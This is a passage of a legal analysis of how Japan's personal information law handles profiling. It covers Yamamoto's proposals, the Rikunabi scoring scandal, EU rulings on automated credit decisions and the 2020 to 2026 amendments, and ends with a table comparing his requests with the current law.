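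The slides divide profiling into two kinds. Sensitive profiling infers sensitive personal information or could seriously disadvantage the person. Yamamoto's examples are predictions of disease, mental state, creditworthiness, suitability for a job, political creed and criminal tendency. General profiling includes guessing a customer's age or hobbies to recommend products. For general profiling, an information bank would only have to tell people that it profiles them and why, with examples.

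For sensitive profiling, he put forward stricter rules as a basis for discussion:

- **Banned categories.** Information banks might refuse to handle predictions of criminal tendency, which do not benefit the person, or of political creed, which could distort elections. This would apply even if the person consented.
- **Barred inputs.** They might not use genetic data or other facts that people cannot change by their own efforts, or supply them to others for sensitive profiling.
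- **Explicit consent.** They would explain the profiling and its risks prominently and obtain consent in advance.
- **Ethics board review.** Each bank's data ethics board would examine the profiling before it began and decide what the bank should explain to users.
- **Human rights impact assessment.** The board would regularly check whether the algorithm was fair and whether it put particular groups at a disadvantage, and feed the results back into its design.
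- **A way to contest scores.** The board would deal with individual objections. The bank might also need a complaints desk, with human involvement where it used scores for certain decisions.

The European influence is clear in the last four items. Yamamoto modelled the advance review on the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for regulating AI. The bans go further than Article 22, which generally lets people consent to an automated decision. They also partly address the objection that companies would respond to a consent rule by adding another box to tick.

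### Questions from the panel

The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *第19回検討会における主な意見（プロファイリング）* summarises the discussion without naming the members who questioned Yamamoto. One asked whether sensitive profiling meant only profiling that revealed facts in the APPI's sensitive category, and Yamamoto replied that he meant something broader.

Another member raised the practical difficulty that companies rarely create an explicit profile. Software used to find likely buyers of a product may select elderly people who live alone, even though nobody has labelled them that way. Yamamoto asked whether the company could work this out afterwards from its records of who had received which message. The difficulty is serious for Yamamoto's scheme, because a company cannot ask for consent to an inference it does not know it is making.

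A third question was whether a lender could use the fact that a loan applicant works for a religious organisation if the applicant agreed. Yamamoto urged caution because applicants might feel obliged to disclose it for fear that silence would lower their score. He suggested describing the employer in more general terms.

Members also doubted that sensitive and general profiling would stay separate in practice. Yamamoto agreed that the line was relative, and suggested that the ethics board should watch general profiling too and reclassify it where necessary. One member proposed banning unfair schemes as well as types of data, citing the job site Rikunabi, which had sold employers predictions of which students would turn down job offers. Yamamoto accepted both approaches.

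### What the panel adopted

The panel's final text of 30 June 2022 keeps most of Yamamoto's scheme as a summary of the discussion. It adopts his two kinds of profiling and the study group's definition, and lists the bans he proposed, the inputs he would bar and the duties he would give the ethics board. It also adds predictions about minors to the examples of sensitive profiling, but notes that it might be better to include only the more dangerous kinds.

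The panel agreed to add much less of the scheme to the certification guidelines. Under the agreed wording, information banks should pay attention to stating purposes, being transparent and collecting no more data than necessary. The wording only "recommends" review by the ethics board. For sensitive profiling, it calls it "desirable" to explain the logic and likely effects and to obtain consent. It contains no list of banned predictions or barred inputs, no human rights impact assessment and no procedure for contesting a score. The panel left for later discussion what to ban and whether to impose the various duties at all.

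The panel explained that information banks were still at an early stage and that rules should not stifle new business models. Some members feared that heavy rules would keep start-ups out of the market.

One late change favoured Yamamoto. Certified information banks could not handle sensitive personal information at all, and the panel's second draft warned them not to "acquire" a profile containing it. The panel changed this to "acquire or infer" in the final version. The change gives the result he wanted for information banks but does little to support his reading of the APPI, because there would have been less reason to add "infer" if "acquire" already covered it.

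### Later developments in the EU

Yamamoto wrote all these works before the EU Court of Justice ruled on credit scoring under Article 22, so the following assessment is not his. The first ruling, in December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose score had contributed to a bank refusing someone a loan. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

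According to *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026), the judgment also ended a debate among lawyers by confirming that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle. Yamamoto had already described it that way, even though its wording refers to a right. The ruling further strengthens his comparison because a lender can no longer assume that putting an employee between the score and the applicant keeps the whole process outside Article 22.

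The second ruling, in February 2025, concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, whose automated credit assessment had led a mobile phone company to refuse a customer a contract. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used the data. Providing a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be. If the company claims a trade secret, it must submit the information to the regulator or the court, which weighs the competing interests. The ruling supports Yamamoto's view that a useful explanation does not require publishing the algorithm. It also means that the telecommunications company that rejected X could not simply have refused to explain its decision.

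Together, the rulings somewhat weaken his argument that these rights are too vague to be of much use without internal controls, since judges have now made two of them much more definite. They do not solve the problem of detection, because both cases began with people who knew that an organisation had turned them down.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its "Digital Omnibus" package, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council. The new text would list the situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also let them use the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision, so a bank could automate loan refusals more easily. This weakens Yamamoto's comparison, because he presents resistance to fully automated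 decisions as a core idea of European data protection since the 1995 directive. But the proposal would keep the applicant's rights to human intervention and to contest the result, the parts of Article 22 he carried over most directly into his plan for information banks.

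## How far the later amendments met his concerns

Yamamoto's February 2019 paper predates the three later amendments. It offers bold readings of the APPI on stated purposes, credit scores and the scraping of social media. It also proposes that companies and public bodies be required to keep the data behind a profile accurate and up to date, and to correct errors quickly.

Yamamoto stresses accuracy because profiles now influence hiring, lending and administrative decisions, and so the course of people's lives. He cites the accuracy rule for companies as Article 19, but it is now Article 22. The current Article 19 bans improper use, a rule that was added later.

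Yamamoto also wants people to be able to move their data between services, and suggests making machine-readable copies the default when a company discloses data. He asks whether it is time to recognise informational self-determination openly. He also describes "manipulative" online advertising, which targets people while they are psychologically vulnerable. In his example, a survey has found that depressed women buy more cosmetics, so a cosmetics company advertises to a woman when it infers from her phone records that she is depressed.

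This section compares the later amendments with these proposals and with his demand for a say in important automated decisions. The comparison is not Yamamoto's own.

### The Rikunabi case and the 2020 amendment

Six months after the paper, a scandal broke over Rikunabi, a leading job site for students. Its operator, Recruit Career, used students' browsing on the site to estimate how likely each was to turn down a job offer, and sold these scores to employers. In August 2019 the PPC found that the company had passed on the scores of 7,983 students without valid consent. By December the count had risen to 26,060.

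An early version of the service exploited a gap in the law. Employers gave Recruit Career the code numbers they had assigned to applicants, along with linked cookies, which are small files that identify a browser. Recruit Career matched the cookies to browsing records and returned a score for each code. Recruit Career could not identify the applicants from the codes, so it treated the scores as non-personal and did not ask for consent, even though the employers could match every code to a name.

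The 2020 amendment closed this gap with what is now Article 31. A business that expects a recipient to turn such information into personal data must confirm that the person has consented before transferring it. This rule would have stopped the early version of Rikunabi's service, but it covers only transfers and is part of what Yamamoto calls the outer moat. An employer that builds its own software to predict which applicants will refuse an offer does not need the data from anyone else, so Article 31 does not affect that employer.

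Article 19 goes further by forbidding a business to use personal information in a way that may encourage or induce unlawful or unjust acts. The PPC's guidelines give the example of an employer that uses applicants' data to discriminate unlawfully against them solely because of their sex or nationality. The ban applies to uses as well as transfers, and a company cannot avoid it by getting consent. But it would probably not help X, the rejected applicant in Yamamoto's story. If the software marked X down for an old "like" on a photograph, X would have to find this out and then persuade the PPC that the result was unlawful or unjust.

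The amendment also widened the right under Article 35 to make a business stop using data. People can now invoke it when the business no longer needs the data, after a serious leak, or when the handling is likely to harm their rights or legitimate interests. As an example of likely harm, the guidelines mention a company that keeps sending direct mail to someone who has asked it to stop. Unlike the GDPR's right to object, this right puts the burden on the person to show likely harm.

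Yamamoto's request about stated purposes was more successful. In guidelines that have applied since April 2022, the PPC tells businesses that analyse people's behaviour or interests to describe their purposes clearly enough for people to foresee the analysis. In one sample notice, the company states that it will calculate a credit score from behavioural records and pass the score to third parties.

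However, the guidelines do not require a separate notice for sensitive inferences. A drugstore chain could announce that it analyses purchases to advertise products suited to members' interests, without disclosing that it also looks for signs of depression. Yamamoto had hoped for more disclosure. He thought that making companies announce any profiling of political beliefs might deter some election abuses, such as those reported about Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that profiled American voters using Facebook data.

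People can now also ask for an electronic copy of their data. The business can choose the file format, so the copy may be hard to use elsewhere.

The 2020 amendment introduced none of the protections in Article 22 of the GDPR. A bank can still refuse a loan automatically, and the APPI does not entitle the applicant to human review, an explanation or a chance to contest the decision.

### The 2021 merger

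Until 2021, Japan had separate statutes for businesses, national administrative bodies and independent administrative agencies, while local governments had their own rules. The 2021 amendment combined the three statutes, set common rules for local governments and put the PPC in charge of the whole system.

A single regulator can now examine both a bank's scoring system and a city's, which matters because Yamamoto's argument about accuracy covers public authorities as well as companies. But the merged Act still has different rules for the two sectors, and the PPC secretariat's summary of its 2024 hearings records complaints that the differences cause difficulty in joint projects. In both sectors, the accuracy rules require only an effort to keep data correct.

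The merger also did little about data passing between companies and the state, which Yamamoto had listed in 2019 as a possible limit of the existing law. His example was T-Card, a loyalty card whose operator had given members' data to the police without warrants. The APPI still lets a company disclose data without consent where another law provides for it. The 2021 amendment changed who supervises profiling by public bodies but added no rule on profiling itself.

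### Profiling in the review of 2023 to 2026

The PPC began its next review in November 2023. After it published interim findings in June 2024, business groups asked it to discuss the basic design of the law before turning to specific changes. The secretariat then held hearings with experts and organisations, including Yamamoto on 3 December 2024.

In its paper for these interviews, it asked whether the law should restrict the purposes of profiling, or involve people more, when a business uses the results to take actions that considerably affect their rights.

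Many interviewees wanted some rule on how businesses process data, including by profiling. They mentioned the relevance of the data used to build a program, the program itself and how its results are handled. Some suggested banning particular practices, such as producing sensitive personal information or exploiting psychological weakness. These ideas are close to Yamamoto's, but the summary does not name the speakers, so it is not evidence that he proposed them.

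Profiling then dropped off the agenda. A PPC chart of issues added after the interviews begins with cases where businesses should not need consent, including AI development. By April 2025, the digest of opinions on the PPC's plans had headings for consent, children, facial data, list brokers, fines and group actions, but none for profiling.

A separate panel had spent part of 2024 studying administrative fines and group actions, meaning lawsuits by consumer organisations to stop violations or recover losses. One contributor to the digest treated both measures as a condition for relaxing consent, and called them and the exemption an inseparable package. The digest does not say who gave each opinion either.

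### The 2026 amendment

The cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026, and parliament passed it on 10 July. Watanabe sums up its approach as opening the entrance and strengthening the exit, meaning that companies can obtain data more easily for some purposes but face heavier penalties if they misuse it.

The main change to the rules on collecting and transferring data is an exemption for statistics. Under the new Article 30-2, a business can give personal data to another without consent if the recipient will use them only to produce statistics or similar general findings. The exemption also lets a business collect, without consent, sensitive personal information that is already public. The government treats the exemption as covering AI development if the resulting model no longer corresponds to particular individuals. For a transfer, both businesses must sign an agreement and publish their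 names and what the recipient intends to produce. The recipient cannot use the data for anything else.

The exemption does not cover profiling individuals. According to Watanabe, studying the purchases of 100,000 people can qualify, but judging one person's creditworthiness cannot. Software that scores individual job applicants generally does not qualify either.

The distinction fits Yamamoto's view that aggregate uses such as AI development need not conflict with individual rights. But one example in his November 2025 slides was medical information with personal traces removed, whereas the Act can allow a hospital to hand over records with names and addresses. The government refused to require hospitals to remove these in every case, because doing so is laborious when the records are free text. It said that supplying names would be illegal if they were plainly unnecessary and easy to delete.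 In the upper house committee, opposition parties proposed excluding sensitive information from the exemption but lost the vote.

Tomohiro Kuroda of Kyoto University Hospital said at a hearing on 19 June that the hospital would be too afraid to provide patient data. Shimbun Akahata, the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, reported that he feared patients and foreign research institutions would lose trust. Yamamoto was not among the four witnesses at the hearing.

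For profiling, the use of a finished model matters more than its development. A company could use the exemption to develop software that detects depression from shopping records, and then run it on its own customers. The exemption does not cover running the software, so the ordinary rules apply, and they still do not specify whether the company needs consent to infer an illness.

#### Fines and group actions

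The new fines would probably cover a repeat of the Rikunabi case. The PPC can impose them for specified violations, including unlawful transfers, when the violation affects more than 1,000 people and the harm is not minor. A company can avoid the fine by showing that it took due care to prevent the violation. This rewards internal controls, much as Yamamoto says the GDPR does, but the threat is weaker because the fine is based on what the company gained from the violation, not on its turnover.

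The fines are unlikely to affect an employer that scores applicants with its own software. Fines for improper use under Article 19 apply to conduct such as giving data to someone likely to use it unlawfully. An employer that rejects applicants based on its own scores has not given their data to anyone.

Parliament left out group actions by consumer organisations, which would have been better placed than individuals to investigate hidden profiling and sue. In an interview with Business Lawyers in May 2026, Katsuya Uga, a scholar who chaired the study group before the 2015 amendment, regretted the omission. He welcomed changes that make it easier for the PPC to issue orders, noting that it had used its emergency power only once in about 20 years.

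#### Faces, children and contact details

The 2026 amendment gives some people a right that resembles the GDPR's right to object. Businesses that use facial recognition data must tell people about it and generally must stop if someone asks, even if they have broken no rule. Parents or other legal representatives can make similar demands about data on children under 16. Both rules have exceptions. The rule on facial recognition partly addresses Yamamoto's 2019 worry that someone might link personal scores to networks of surveillance cameras. The amendment does not give adults a similar right when a bank scores them on their account movements.

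A new duty to give priority to children's best interests could also restrain some profiling. Watanabe thinks it may guide how officials treat biased recommendation algorithms and designs that encourage dependence. During the debates, legislators raised the possibility that companies would link parents' incomes to children's school results and discriminate on that basis.

Article 31-2 bans improper uses, like those Article 19 covers, of information that lets a business reach someone without knowing who they are, such as an email address or online identifier. According to Watanabe, a business could break this rule by picking out psychologically vulnerable people and contacting them. The rule might cover the cosmetics company Yamamoto describes, though much would depend on whether the PPC regarded the advertising as unjust.

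#### What parliament said about profiling

The Act contains no general rule on profiling. Legislators asked the government how it would regulate companies that used the results of AI development in hiring, lending, insurance or pricing, and whether Japan needed rules like those in the GDPR. The government replied that Article 19 and the laws against discrimination in particular fields would deal with such cases.

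Committees in both houses attached resolutions to the bill. Item 5 of each refers to reports that companies can now infer creed and other sensitive facts accurately from purchases and the advertisements people view. Both committees asked the government to keep studying how to regulate profiling, drawing on foreign laws. The upper house committee also wanted safeguards for AI development to take account of the risk that a model might infer sensitive personal information.

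Such resolutions are not legally binding, but they show that legislators recognised the problem Yamamoto had described. They offer little support for his reading of "acquire", because there would be less reason to keep studying inference if the consent rule already covered it.

### Why Japan has no general rule

The government's answer in parliament is consistent with how it has long described the APPI. In its paper for the 2024 interviews, the PPC calls the Act a general law containing the minimum rules necessary for every private industry. Stricter rules can come from special laws, guidelines or industry codes. Yamamoto raised the option of industry laws in 2017.

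The Rikunabi case partly supports this argument, because the labour authorities also took action against Recruit Career under employment law. But such laws do not cover every important decision, and anti-discrimination laws protect people only on certain grounds. An employer that rejects X because of an obscure correlation may not break any of these laws.

Industry objected to tighter regulation in general. In *「個人情報保護法のいわゆる3年ごと見直しの検討の充実に向けた視点」について* (2024), the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, called the use of data one of the most important factors in Japan's competitiveness. It wanted the PPC to study business practice, assess the effects of new rules and confirm the need for them before acting. Shimpo notes in *個人情報保護法の制度的課題と令和 7 年改正に向けた考察* that businesses also opposed administrative fines during the review. One contributor to the PPC's digest argued that Japan should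 not tighten its rules merely to match foreign laws.

The demand for evidence is reasonable, but as in 2014, it is hard to meet while profiling stays hidden. In the Rikunabi case, the evidence emerged only after employers had bought the scores.

In its wider plans, the government also favoured making data easier to use. According to the PPC's January 2026 policy, the amendment was meant to fit with a national programme on data use that the cabinet had adopted in June 2025. The parliamentary resolutions likewise urge the government not to discourage AI development.

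The PPC's October 2026 outline of the detailed rules covers the statistics exemption, contractors and data leaks, with other topics to follow. Watanabe expects profiling to be a major issue in the next full review. The Act requires such a review every three years after it takes effect, so if the main provisions start in July 2028, the next one may not come until 2031.

### Yamamoto's requests and the present law

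The table includes provisions of the 2026 amendment that have not yet taken effect.

| Yamamoto's request | What the law provides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies name sensitive profiling as a purpose | Guidelines require purposes that let people foresee the analysis, but no separate notice for sensitive inferences | Partly met |
| Companies get consent before inferring sensitive facts | Article 20(2) requires consent for "acquiring" them; no amendment says whether this includes inference | Unmet |
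| People can opt out of profiling | Article 35 lets people stop uses likely to harm them; broader rights cover facial data and children under 16 | Partly met |
| Mass scraping of social media for profiling counts as improper acquisition | No specific rule; the 2026 exemption allows collection of public sensitive data for AI development, but not for profiling individuals | Unmet |
| Data used for profiling are accurate, and people can correct them | Businesses must try to keep data accurate; people can correct facts, but have no clear right to correct a prediction | Partly met |
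| Credit scores count as sensitive personal information | The definition does not include them | Unmet |
| People can get their data in machine-readable form | People can request an electronic copy, but the business chooses the format | Partly met |
| The law limits manipulative advertising | Articles 19 and 31-2 ban improper uses, without mentioning such advertising | Partly met |
| People can take part in important automated decisions | The APPI gives no general right to human review, an explanation or a way to contest the result | Unmet |
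| The law openly recognises informational self-determination | The Act does not name such a right; the PPC lists loss of control over data as a risk | Unmet |
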